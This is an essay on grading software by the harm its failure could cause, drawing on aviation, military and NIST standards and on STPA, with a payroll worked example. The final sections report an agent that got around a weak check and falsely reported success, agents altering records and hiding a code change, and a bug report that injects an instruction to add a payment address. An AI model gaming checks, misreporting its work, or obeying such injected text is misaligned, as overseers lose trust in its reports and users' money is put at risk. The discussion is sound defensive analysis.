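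Even the correlation is hard to measure, because serious accidents are rare, the standard has changed over the years, and some assessors seem more lenient than others. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), a paper for the same workshop, adds that no company's practice matches a standard exactly.

Rushby suggested several reasons for the good record that have little to do with the text of DO-178C. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the industry learns from them. New airliners closely resemble old ones. Few companies develop aircraft systems, most have long experience, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Rushby worried that outsourcing was weakening some of these protections. He also thought that a single standard might suit airliners better than medical devices, which vary much more.

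A payroll team that borrows the levels gets none of these other protections, so it can't assume the levels will work as well for payroll as they seem to for aircraft.

### The C-130J study

The best-known comparison of Levels A and B comes from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Analysts examined its software for the UK Ministry of Defence using static analysis, which checks code without running it and can find errors such as reading a variable before giving it a value.

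German and Mooney (2001), in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, described what the ministry had learned from such work. German published the figures in a later version in CrossTalk (2003), a defence software journal. The programs had 3,000 to 300,000 lines, and their functions included flight control, engine control and anti-skid braking. The table gives anomalies per thousand lines of code.

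| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | – | 4 | – |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At the average rate for Ada, that would be roughly one in every 4,000 lines.

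German reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. Only Level A required MC/DC, the standard's strictest coverage measure. He concluded that even very extensive testing leaves anomalies for static analysis to find. But he gave no separate figures for the two levels, so readers can't tell how large a difference might have gone undetected.

### Had anyone tested the code yet?

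Daniels, who led one of the teams that did the analysis in about 1996, rejects German's conclusion about the levels. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), he recalls that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification. If so, many of the Level A programs had not yet had the extra checks that were supposed to make them better than Level B programs.

He also objected to how the analysts counted anomalies. They recorded about seven categories, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

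A recent example shows how much the definition matters. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes running an analysis tool on part of a widely used process automation system. The tool raised 2,462 findings, or about 15 per thousand lines. After engineers reviewed them and narrowed the code under study, eight significant findings remained, or 0.07 per thousand lines.

Accounts conflict on when the C-130J analysis took place. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold SPARK, places the analysis after the aircraft's certification and mentions safety-critical errors in code already certified to Level A. The brochure also reports no statistically significant difference between Levels A and B. But Praxis had a product to promote, and its brochure puts SPARK's error rate at a tenth of Ada's, while German's averages put it at about a sixth.

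Granville and Harrison (1998) described the assessment while the ministry was still waiting for its first aircraft. This timing fits Daniels's account a little better, although an aircraft may be certified before a particular customer receives it.

German also found surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run, in software at both levels. Measuring coverage should expose dead code, because no test can reach it. Its presence suggests that the developers had not finished their coverage work, though they may have done it badly instead.

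Daniels's recollection has varied somewhat. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, said only that "in many cases" the analysis came before testing was complete. In a second message in 2019, Daniels acknowledged that some of the software might have been through full verification. Aerosystems, another company, analysed about half of the software, and the Praxis brochure describes only that company's work. The two accounts may partly describe different programs.

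The study therefore can't show whether finished Level A software is better than finished Level B software or just as good. The analysts looked only at those two levels, so the study provides no evidence about Levels C and D.

The comparison of languages is more convincing, and Daniels accepts it. But it included only one SPARK program, and the best C program had fewer anomalies than the average Ada program. Ellims (2019) pointed out in *Thorough Test Suite?* that the people writing in SPARK may have been better programmers.

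German's experience also supports having a second person read the code. He found that independent code walkthroughs were the most effective way to remove anomalies and detected up to about 60% of them.

The worst program in the table, with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, is modest evidence that certification works, because an engineer acting for the FAA rejected it. Lockheed bought a replacement from another company. Daniels, who analysed the rejected program, found that its code did not match its design and its design did not match its requirements. He later heard that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the code. Graydon and Holloway list giving certifiers grounds to refuse bad software as one way a standard could be said to work, even if meeting every objective doesn't guarantee good software.

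### Whether stricter coverage finds more mistakes

Another way to compare the levels is to study one check that separates them, such as MC/DC. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, did this with about 6,000 lines of C that controlled which way the science satellite HETE-2 pointed. They first tested whether the software did what it was supposed to do, then measured MC/DC and added tests to cover what the first tests had missed.

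Most of the gaps were in code that handles errors, such as a failed sensor. The added tests found several mistakes that the original tests had missed, including one that crashed the program after it selected an invalid magnetometer reading.

The coverage work also exposed a mistake in how the software checked whether the satellite's solar paddles were open. Originally, 1 meant open. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value for "all open" became 15, but parts of the program still checked for 1. With the paddles open, the software would have used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The original tests had run this code, but the error changed the results too little for anyone to notice.

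This is good evidence for measuring coverage, which took about 40% of the total testing time. It is much weaker evidence for Level A over Level B, because Level B already requires decision coverage. Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC and decision coverage are identical. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC would have found, and they judged it harmless. Decision coverage could also have found the paddle mistake, although they attribute this to the decision containing an "or" instead of an "and".

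They recognised that one program could not settle the matter. They also noticed a side effect of MC/DC. Programmers can make it easier to reach by splitting complicated decisions into nested simple ones, but this makes the code harder to read and more error-prone.

Tools can now generate tests automatically to reach a coverage target. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues question how well such tests find faults. When researchers compared generated tests with the same number of random ones, the random tests found more faults in some cases.

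One explanation is that a test can run faulty code without revealing the fault. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013) report in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the value of MC/DC depends heavily on how the program is structured and which variables the tests check. In the case of the satellite's paddle mistake, for example, the tests ran the faulty line but nobody saw anything wrong in the output.

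These findings are consistent with the satellite study because the two used coverage differently. Dupuy and Leveson first wrote tests of the software's functions, then used coverage to find what those tests had missed, much as DO-178C requires. The generated tests were created to achieve coverage. A team that tells a coding agent to "get coverage to 100%" is asking for this second, less reliable kind of test.

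### Why testing cannot settle the question

Butler and Finelli showed why measuring how often finished software fails is infeasible at the failure rates that matter most for aircraft. At those rates, a developer therefore cannot use such measurement in place of the levels.

Even a billion hours without a failure would not be conclusive. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours, the program would have to run for about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, because e^(−4.6) is about 0.01. That would take 1,000 computers running day and night about 525 years. If the program failed and the developer fixed it, the test would have to start again because the fix would have changed the program.

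A test gives little assurance about a period much longer than the test itself. If an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T / (T + t). A million hours without a failure would therefore give a 50% chance of a million more, and about a 0.1% chance of a billion more.

Rare faults can still matter. One fault in Stroud's example occurred when a clock ticked over while the program was copying the clock's value in two halves. On a single device that read the clock once a second, the fault would occur about once in 21 years, so a tester would be unlikely to see it. At a site with 60 of the devices, it would occur about every four months.

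### Confidence that no faults remain

Rushby, building on earlier work by other researchers, argues that extra reviews and coverage can support claims of such low failure rates, even if testing can't, by raising confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Software without such faults will not fail dangerously however long it runs.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this as a formula. Let p be the probability that a program has no dangerous faults, and q the probability that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is:

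p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the developer's checks justify 99% confidence that the program has no dangerous faults, and a faulty program would fail on average once in 10,000 flights. A faulty program would then have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure, and practically no chance of completing 100 million. The overall chance of 10,000 flights without a failure is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.37, or about 99.4%. For 100 million flights it is still 99%, because the 0.99 does not depend on the number of flights.

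On this theory, a higher level is useful because it justifies a higher p. If Level B justified only 95% confidence, the chance of 100 million flights without a failure would be 95% instead of 99%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has established the real ones.

Regulators also want some protection in case the program has a fault. Flight tests help, but a new aircraft type may make only about 1,000 flights before certification, while the whole fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. Rushby and colleagues suggest that at first the regulator needs only enough confidence for a small fleet flying for perhaps six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

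Rushby is sceptical that Level A makes dangerous faults as rare as one program in a billion. From known incidents, he estimated that recent aircraft software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. He thought it plausible that testing the whole aircraft would keep even faulty software to less than one failure in a thousand. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so perhaps one Level A program in 10,000 has a dangerous fault. This rough estimate suggests that testing, as well as the Level A objectives, contributed to the good record.

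The theory holds software to a stricter standard than DO-178C does. Rushby distinguishes correct software, which meets its written requirements, from perfect software, which does what the requirements should have said. The 737 MAX software was not perfect in this sense, though it may have been correct.

Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C likewise treats the extra work at Level A as grounds for confidence. If those grounds are sound, then across many programs, a smaller share should have dangerous faults at Level A than at Level B. With the invented figures above, the shares would be about 10 in every 1,000 programs at Level A and 50 in every 1,000 at Level B. Researchers could look for such a difference if they had the data.

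### Experiments that could compare the levels

In 2014, Daniels proposed verifying an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to several levels. One team would verify it to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B and then Level A. The researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent.

This would show how many additional mistakes each level catches and what they cost to find, which a team designing its own grades needs to know. It would not show how many mistakes the standard prevents, because the program would already exist. With only two teams, a difference between Levels C and D might also reflect the engineers' skill. Several teams at each level would make a fairer test.

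Graydon and Holloway discuss a wider range of studies. Researchers could use bug and accident reports to see whether software at higher levels has fewer dangerous faults. They could also ask assessors how they interpret the same objective, or plant faults in code and count how many the reviewers find. Companies are reluctant to release their records, so Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted organisation could collect and anonymise them. Experienced engineers are also hard to recruit for experiments, but employers might agree to lend them.

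Rushby and colleagues proposed first asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that had met all seven objectives for checking low-level requirements might ever fail because those requirements were wrong. The researchers could then compare the estimates with the number of such systems that had been in service without this kind of failure.

In 2019, Daniels and others were still arguing about the C-130J figures, which suggests that nobody had run his experiment by then. Levy and Perl also relied on the accident record when they argued for DO-178 in 2026, and they did not compare one level with another.

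## Judging consequence when nobody has done a hazard analysis

Most software teams have nothing like the hazard assessment that assigns aircraft software its level. They can borrow a simpler grading scheme or do a small hazard analysis.

A reviewer needs to know how much harm a mistake in a particular piece of code could do. Borrowing an existing grading scheme is quicker, but most such schemes grade something else.

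### Grading the information or the mission

US federal agencies grade their computer systems under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each type of information, the agency's management considers what would happen if someone saw it without permission, altered or destroyed it, or cut off access to it. Management grades each of these three impacts as low if the harm to the agency or to individuals would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

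For each of the three impacts, a system takes the highest grade of any information it holds. In NIST's example, a power plant's control system holds both sensor readings and routine office records. Altering the office records would have a low impact, but altering the sensor readings would have a high one, so the system's grade for alteration is high.

FIPS 199 is of limited use to code reviewers because it grades information, not programs. NIST acknowledged that programs could have grades too, but left them out for simplicity, assuming the information's grades would cover the worst case. Every part of a payroll system would share the same grades, so a reviewer could not use them to tell whether the tax calculation matters more than the font on the payslips.

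NIST also suggests grades for common types of information in its *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008). For managing payroll, the guide suggests low for all three impacts. For payments, including salaries, it suggests moderate for alteration and low for the other two. It calls payment processes "generally tolerant of delay", which may be true for a government agency but not for an employee whose rent is due. It warns that small changes can accumulate into large overpayments, but leaves out how long an error would take to detect. Agencies are supposed to adjust these grades to their own circumstances, and NIST has since issued a working draft of a revised guide.

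NASA classifies software mainly by its role in the agency's work, considering how NASA uses the software, how critical the system is to major programs, how much people depend on it, how complex it is, and how much NASA has invested. Class A is for human space flight, and Class F is for business and office software. If more than one class seems to fit, the higher one applies, and NASA's Chief Engineer settles disputes. Projects must also keep records of an independent assessment of each classification.

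NASA lists its payroll software in Class F, along with its public website. This is reasonable for an agency whose main concern is its missions, but it doesn't help a payroll team decide what to review. NASA uses a hazard analysis, not these classes, to decide whether software is safety-critical, and safety-critical software must be in Class D or higher.

### Grading what the software is able to do

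NIST took a different approach in 2021, when a presidential order on cybersecurity called for a definition of critical software. NIST listed five attributes, including running with elevated privileges, controlling access to data, and performing a function critical to trust. Software is critical if it has any of the five, or directly depends on a component that does.

An engineer can often apply this definition from the design alone. It would cover the payroll system's login library but probably not the tax calculation, because it concerns security and not wrong results. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

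The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012), combines severity with how much control the software has. Like DO-178C, it does not use a failure rate for software. It replaces likelihood with the opportunity for something else to intervene. The table gives the resulting index, from 1 (most work) to 5 (no work).

| What the software controls | Catastrophic: a death, or $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: a lost work day, or $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: less than that |
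|---|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone, and nothing can step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| It acts alone, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Its commands need someone or something else to complete them, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It only informs people's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developer analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and does in-depth safety tests. At index 2, the developer no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3, the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests.

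Suppose a payroll system sends $120 million to employees' banks every month. Losing even a tenth of that would be catastrophic on this scale. If the system sends the money by itself, its index is 1. The index would still be 1 if the company's treasurer had two days to stop the payment, because one safeguard doesn't change the index for a catastrophic loss, even when there is time to use it. The company would need several independent safeguards to reach index 2.

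This scheme is the closest of the four to what a reviewer needs, and the only one with money amounts. But it was written for software that controls hardware, and a team can use it only after the project and its contractor have identified the hazards. A designated official also has to accept the remaining risk. The thresholds suit a very large organisation. A $500,000 loss is marginal to the Department of Defense but could close a small company.

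### Grading how much an outage would hurt

Many companies sort their services into numbered tiers. The top tier typically contains services whose outages customers would notice within minutes, such as login and payment, and the bottom tier contains internal tools that people can do without for a day. The team that runs a service often proposes its tier.

A tier usually comes with a target for how much of the time the service should work. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, an allowance Google calls an error budget. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains that error budgets worked well for web services that stored little data of their own, but do not suit losses that must never happen, such as privacy breaches and lost data.

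A program that runs payroll once a month could pay everyone twice in a few minutes. A tier based on downtime would still rank it near the bottom, because it could be down for most of the month without anyone noticing.

| Scheme | What it grades | Who decides | What it misses in a payroll system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 | Information, and the system holding it | The organisation's management | Differences between programs in the same system |
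| NIST's 2021 definition | Privileges and security functions | Anyone who applies the definition | Wrong calculations |
| NASA's classes | Importance to NASA's work | The project, with an independent assessment | Differences between business programs |
| MIL-STD-882E | Severity and control | The project and contractor, with an official accepting the risk | Nothing obvious, but the team has to find the hazards first |
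| Service tiers | Harm from an outage | Usually the team that runs the service | Software that keeps running and does the wrong thing |

### How System-Theoretic Process Analysis works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. An analyst can use it on a design document before anyone writes code. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which may happen even when every component works as designed.

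The analyst first lists the losses, meaning outcomes that nobody would accept. For commercial software, *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) includes lost revenue, lost trust and breaking the law as well as injury. The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which can be a program or a person, changes something and receives feedback about its state.

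An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not take it when it should.
- The controller takes the wrong action, or one that is inadequate.
- It takes the action at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues for too long.

The analyst then considers four kinds of cause. The controller may make a bad decision despite good feedback, the feedback may be wrong or missing, the command may never arrive, or the thing being controlled may not respond properly.

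Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate this with a 2021 outage at Google. A program there monitors how much of its quota (its allowance of computing resources) each internal service uses, and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its full quota. This is unsafe if the program lowers a quota below what the service needs.

In the 2021 case, the program received far too low a usage figure for a critical service. It worked as designed and calculated a much smaller quota. It waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a message about it. The smaller quota then caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated quotas, but had understood less about where its usage figures came from.

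### What Google found when it used the method

Google first used STPA in 2020. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that in an early trial, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that later analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of ways things could go wrong. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus write in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical systems at Google.

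One published example concerns road closures on Google Maps. Another organisation sends Google lists of closed roads. In the original design, a program compared each new list with the previous one and passed on only the differences. If a new closure failed to reach Google Maps, the next comparison would show no change, so the program would never try again and drivers would keep seeing the road as open. Klein and colleagues point out that no component would have failed. They put the work of dealing with the flaw during design at 26 engineer-hours, compared with months if it had reached production.

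These results are encouraging, but they come from people who use and teach the method. They judged for themselves which incidents it would have prevented, and they do not compare it with an ordinary design review of the same length. The road closure example is better evidence that the method can find real flaws, because anyone can follow the reasoning and see that the design would have gone wrong.

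STPA is also hard to learn. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that only about half the people who registered for a three-day workshop attended, and that most of those did not go on to analyse their own systems. People found it particularly hard to choose the right amount of detail. A typical diagram of a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, but one with only four immediately revealed missing feedback. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineers describe adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

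### A shorter procedure

A team that only needs to grade its components can use the main ideas of STPA without the full method:

1. Name the losses that the organisation or its users could not accept.
2. List the actions the software can take that affect anything outside it.
3. For each action, ask which wrong version would cause each loss, using the four ways above.
4. Trace every component that could trigger the wrong action, including those that supply its data or permissions.
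5. Record what would stop the wrong action, how people would notice it, and whether they could undo it.

Suppose a payroll system pays 40,000 people an average of $3,000 a month after tax, or $120 million in total. The losses might be late or incorrect pay, money lost by the company, leaked private details, or a breach of tax law. The system's actions include calculating tax, sending payments, issuing payslips and letting people change their bank details.

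The payout job, which sends the payments to the bank, can go wrong in all four ways. It might not run, leaving 40,000 people without pay. It might pay everyone twice, sending out an extra $120 million. It might run before a clerk has entered the month's last corrections. Or it might stop after 25,000 payments. If someone then restarted it from the beginning, it would pay those people again, at a cost of $75 million.

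Tracing the causes leads to other components. For example, the payout job might mark a payment as made once it has sent the instruction, without checking that the bank received it. If the bank didn't receive it, the person would not be paid until they complained. This flaw is much like the one in the road closure design.

### Grading the payroll components

The team also has to define the grades. In this example, a component is high if a mistake could put more than $1 million at risk or cause serious, irreversible harm. It is medium if the amount is between $50,000 and $1 million and people can correct the mistake, and low if the amount is smaller and they can correct it within days. These limits are invented, and a real company should base its own on what it and its employees could absorb.

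| Component | Plausible bad mistake | Amount at risk | Can people undo it? | When would someone notice? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout job | Pays everyone twice | $120 million | Partly, if banks and employees return the money | Within hours, but after the money has gone | High |
| Tax calculation | Takes $5 too much from everyone each month | $2.4 million over a year | Mostly, but former employees are harder to repay | Perhaps at the end of the tax year | High |
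| Login library | Lets an attacker redirect 200 people's pay and read everyone's records | $600,000, plus the leak | Not the leak | On payday, or never for the leak | High |
| Monthly totals page | Leads managers to approve too much overtime | $300,000 | Mostly | When the accounts close | Medium |
| Payslip layout | Cuts off a column, and 2,000 people phone to ask about it | $20,000 at $10 a call | Yes, by reissuing the payslips | The same day | Low |

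The amount at risk from a repeated mistake is the number of people affected multiplied by the error per payday and the number of paydays before someone notices. For the tax calculation, that is 40,000 × $5 × 12, or $2.4 million. A mistake of $80 per person would come to $3.2 million in the first month, but employees would probably complain at once and the company could correct it on the next payday. The smaller mistake may do nearly as much damage because it is easier to overlook. Leaving out the time to detection, as Stine and colleagues do, can therefore make a grade too low.

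The team could lower a grade by adding a safeguard outside the component, but it should check which mistakes the safeguard would catch. Holding back any payslip whose tax had changed by more than $40 since the previous month would stop the $80 mistake but not the $5 one, so the tax calculation should keep its high grade. Recalculating a varied sample of payslips before each payday, using the tax authority's published tables, would catch both and might justify a medium grade.

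Similarly, a two-day wait before the bank releases the money helps only if someone receives the total and knows they are expected to check it. The weeks-long delay in Google's quota program prevented nothing.

Teams often count on rolling back to the previous version of the software. Klein and colleagues list several reasons why this might fail. The engineer on call may not have permission, someone may cancel the rollback with a general stop button, or the old version may need a service that the company has since turned off. Even a successful rollback would not bring back the $120 million, so grading should depend on whether people can undo the effect rather than the change to the code.

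The payslip layout's low grade is right only if the layout code receives one person's finished figures and cannot change them. If the same code also chooses whose figures to display, a mistake could show employees each other's pay. Nobody could undo that disclosure, so the component's grade would be high.

### Libraries whose users are unknown

The payroll team can find out what uses its own login library, but someone who publishes a library for anyone to download cannot trace every use. A rounding function might end up in a game or in a program that calculates drug doses.

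Each team that uses such a library can grade its own use and check each new version as thoroughly as that grade requires. The payroll team would then treat a new version of the rounding library as a change to the tax calculation. This makes more sense than giving every such library the highest grade, which would be safe but impractical.

The publisher can still tell which changes are riskier. Adding a new function is less likely to harm existing users than changing what an old function returns, because no program calls the new one yet. Inside a company, a search of all the code will usually find most of a library's users. If the search is incomplete, the library should keep the highest grade that any likely user would need.

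### Small harms to many people

A shop that overcharges by one cent on 100 million sales takes $1 million it should not have. No customer would call a one-cent overcharge serious, so a team that considers only the worst effect on one person would underrate the mistake's severity.

A team can also misjudge the harm by considering only the total. If the payroll system takes $5 too much from each of 40,000 people, the total is $200,000. If it fails to pay 50 people who were each due $4,000, the total is the same, but some of them may miss a rent payment. The team should record both the total and the worst effect on one person, then use whichever gives the higher grade.

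The same applies to harms other than money. If a fault makes ten million people wait an extra minute, they lose about 19 years in total. The organisation's management should decide whether that matters as much as one serious injury before a reviewer has to, because the answer depends on values.

### Security flaws in unimportant components

Accidents and attacks require different questions about consequence. Torens explains in *Safety versus Security in Aviation, Comparing DO-178C with Security Standards* that safety work tries to prevent chains of random failures, but an attacker can cause such a chain deliberately.

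Engineers can show that an accident is very unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of the independent faults it would require. This calculation doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows how to cause each fault can cause them all at once.

For each component, the team should also ask what an attacker could do with complete control of it. The payslip layout program might use an old image library with a flaw that lets an attacker run their own commands. If the program's database account can only read finished payslips, the attacker could still steal those. If it can also change bank details, the attacker could redirect people's pay. Either would be worse than a missing column and could raise the component's grade.

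The team could keep the layout's grade low for ordinary mistakes and give it a separate security grade. A change to the payslip's margins would get the low grade, while a change to the image library or the database account would get the security grade. Torens describes a similar separation in aviation, where the security standard DO-356A has its own assurance levels from 0 to 3. If the team prefers a single grade, it should use the higher of the layout's two grades.

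### Losses that are not injuries

Some harms are hard to express in money. A leak of medical records may cost a company little but harm the patients for years, and a wrong decision about benefits may leave someone without food. Stine and colleagues note that a missed payment can be life-threatening when it is a benefit rather than a salary.

The Department of Defense rates injury, environmental damage and financial loss on separate scales and uses the most severe result. A software team could do the same with money, privacy, legal duties and harm to individuals, instead of converting every loss into dollars. For example, it might rate leaking one person's bank details as medium and leaking a thousand people's as high.

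Setting thresholds still means comparing different kinds of harm. The Department of Defense puts a death and a loss of $10 million in the same category, so it requires similar work to prevent either. A team that writes its own thresholds should expect people to disagree with some of them. Someone with authority over the whole system should approve them, not only the programmers whose work they affect.

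### Whether AI can do the grading

Language models should be well suited to some of this work. The payroll team has 16 questions to consider, because each of its four main actions can go wrong in four ways, and a model could draft answers to all of them in minutes. It could also search the code for everything that calls the tax calculation. People tend to get bored with this kind of work and skip parts of it.

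The hardest parts depend on facts that are seldom in the code. A model cannot infer from the monthly totals page that managers use it to approve overtime unless someone has written that down. It may also lack the bank's deadline for corrections, or the fact that the clerk who used to check the totals has left. It cannot decide for the company how much a privacy breach matters. Google's engineers describe STPA as a process driven by people, so their results do not show how well a model would do it without people.

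A second model would be only a partial check. If both models are given the same incomplete description of the payroll system, both will probably miss how managers use the totals page.

A team can use its own past changes to test an AI grader. It could choose changes whose effects it now knows, including some that caused serious incidents, and give the grader only the information that was available before each change. The most important errors to look for are grades that are too low. The team should also describe the same change in different ways, such as "fix a typo" and "change the tax table", to see whether the grade depends on the description rather than the code.

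If the model gives a high enough grade to all 100 serious changes in a test, the calculation used for an AI code reviewer suggests that it would miss fewer than 3% of similar changes. But if agents submit ten serious changes a day, a 3% miss rate would still let one through with too low a grade about every three days.

Few teams have records of 100 serious changes, so most could not show even that much. Until a team has better evidence, it can let the model raise a component's grade but require a person to approve any reduction. The model could then help find connections that people have missed, and its mistakes would mostly add review time.

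## Which assumptions of the standards fail for AI-written software

The argument for applying the standards to coding agents is an analogy. DO-178C and IEC 62304 require stricter checks on software whose failure could do more harm. Code written by agents also ranges from harmless to very dangerous, so teams should scale their checks on it in the same way.

Scaling checks to the harm of failure still makes sense when an agent writes the code. If a payroll system takes too much tax from 40,000 people, they lose the same money whether a person or an agent wrote the calculation. But the same checks may not work, because they rely on conditions that hold in an aircraft company and may not hold elsewhere. DO-178C rarely gives reasons for its objectives, so a team usually can't look up which conditions each one depends on. The way the standards operate suggests at least six, concerning requirements,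 evidence, honest authors, harm during development, outside approval and cost.

### Requirements from outside the software team

Holloway and Graydon point out that software that meets its requirements isn't necessarily safe. In aviation, one can reasonably infer safety from correctness because a separate safety process supplies both the requirements and the software level. The text of DO-178C makes this dependence so hard to see that some critics of the standard seem unaware of it.

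In some fields outside aviation, developers usually write their own requirements. Holloway and Graydon warn that such a community "would not be well-served by adopting DO-178C alone". Most teams that use coding agents probably work this way too, and agents can make the problem worse by filling gaps in a request without telling anyone.

Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent to let employees split their pay between two bank accounts. The request doesn't cover what to do if one account has closed. The agent decides to send the whole amount to the open account, writes this down as a requirement and implements it. A reviewer compares the code with the requirement and finds that they match. But the open account may belong to the employee's former partner, and the employee may have meant to send only $300 a month there.

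The best reply is that human teams have always had this problem and can reduce it without an aircraft maker's safety department. A small hazard analysis can supply much of what is missing. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, applied STPA to a flight guidance system and found three times as many safety problems in its requirements as a fault tree analysis did. Leveson developed STPA, so the comparison is not neutral, but it suggests that teams can find bad requirements before anyone writes code.

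The assumption therefore fails for most ordinary teams, but they can make it hold. Someone other than the agent has to decide which losses matter, and the agent should list every decision that the request left open. In the payroll example, a person could read that list in a few minutes and would probably question the decision about the closed account.

The repair will be harder to maintain if agents change the design quickly, because a hazard analysis may be out of date within days. Holloway and Graydon raise a similar doubt about aviation, where software may become so interconnected with the rest of the aircraft that safety assessment and software development can no longer be separate.

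### What cheap evidence shows

DO-178C relies on documents such as plans, test results, review records, and traces that link each requirement to its code and tests. In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon had to assume that these documents were, among other things, complete, consistent and unambiguous, because the standard isn't always clear about how a developer should show this.

When people write the documents, they can catch errors in the process. An engineer who traces 400 requirements to the code has to look at all 400, and may notice one that makes no sense. Heimdahl and colleagues call this "collateral validation and verification". They warned that automation might reduce it, and that nobody knew how much harm this would do.

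An agent can produce all 400 traces in minutes. They may be more accurate than a tired engineer's, but they no longer show that a person has thought about the requirements. The same applies to a plan, a hazard log or a 20-page review report.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes agents building software with machine-checked proofs, warns that agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), another project on proved software, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

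Evidence that someone else can rerun should count for what it demonstrates, however little effort it took to produce. For example, if a file contains 200 payslips with tax figures from the tax authority's published tables, anyone can run the payroll program on them and compare the results. It doesn't matter whether an agent assembled the file in a minute, as long as the figures came from the tables.

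This reply is weaker when the record reports someone's judgement. "Reviewed the rounding rules and found no problems" is useful only if a competent reviewer considered the rules. An agent could write the same sentence after a careful or careless review, and the reader couldn't tell which.

Spot checks can restore some of the value of agent-written documents. If 10% of the 400 traces are wrong, an engineer who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one bad trace. The check covers only the traces, so the engineer still has to read the requirements.

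A team can therefore keep relying on repeatable tests and proofs, provided they check the right thing. The standards' assumption fails for paperwork that was useful mainly because writing it made a person think. Requiring more of that paperwork from an agent at higher grades would not make the software much safer.

### Attackers and dishonest authors

The standards' checks are designed to find accidental mistakes, but they may also catch some deliberate ones. For example, if someone adds a hidden branch that redirects one employee's pay, requirements-based tests will probably never run it, and a structural coverage tool will report the gap. But an attacker could weaken an existing check instead of adding a branch, or could add a plausible requirement and a test to cover the branch.

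Aviation addresses attacks mainly through separate security standards, such as DO-326A, which LDRA's *Overcoming the business challenges of next-generation Avionics Software Certification* discusses alongside DO-178C. Coding agents make it harder to keep safety and security separate, because an attacker may be able to influence an agent through the bug reports, web pages and other people's libraries it reads while working. For example, a stranger could submit a bug report that includes an instruction to add a new address to the list of approved payment services. A human programmer would probably find this suspicious, but an agent might treat it as part of the task.

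The agent might also have aims that differ from its users'. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described agents altering records and hiding a code change.

Companies already face dishonest employees and compromised libraries, and they still find it useful to review critical code more closely, which is a good reason to keep grading by consequence. But grading works less well against attackers than against accidental mistakes, because an attacker who knows the grading scheme will try to get a harmful change into the lowest grade, where it gets the least review.

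Random checks offer limited protection. If reviewers read 5% of low-grade changes, an attacker who needs only one bad change has a 95% chance of getting it through unread. It is safer to restrict what low-grade code, such as the payslip layout, can access, so that it can't do serious damage whatever it contains.

The assumption that defects are honest mistakes fails wherever outsiders can influence what an agent reads. Isolation and a separate security grade can solve part of this problem. They don't help with code that needs dangerous permissions to do its job, such as a program that sends payments, so reviewers of such code need to consider deliberate harm.

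### Harm while the agent is working

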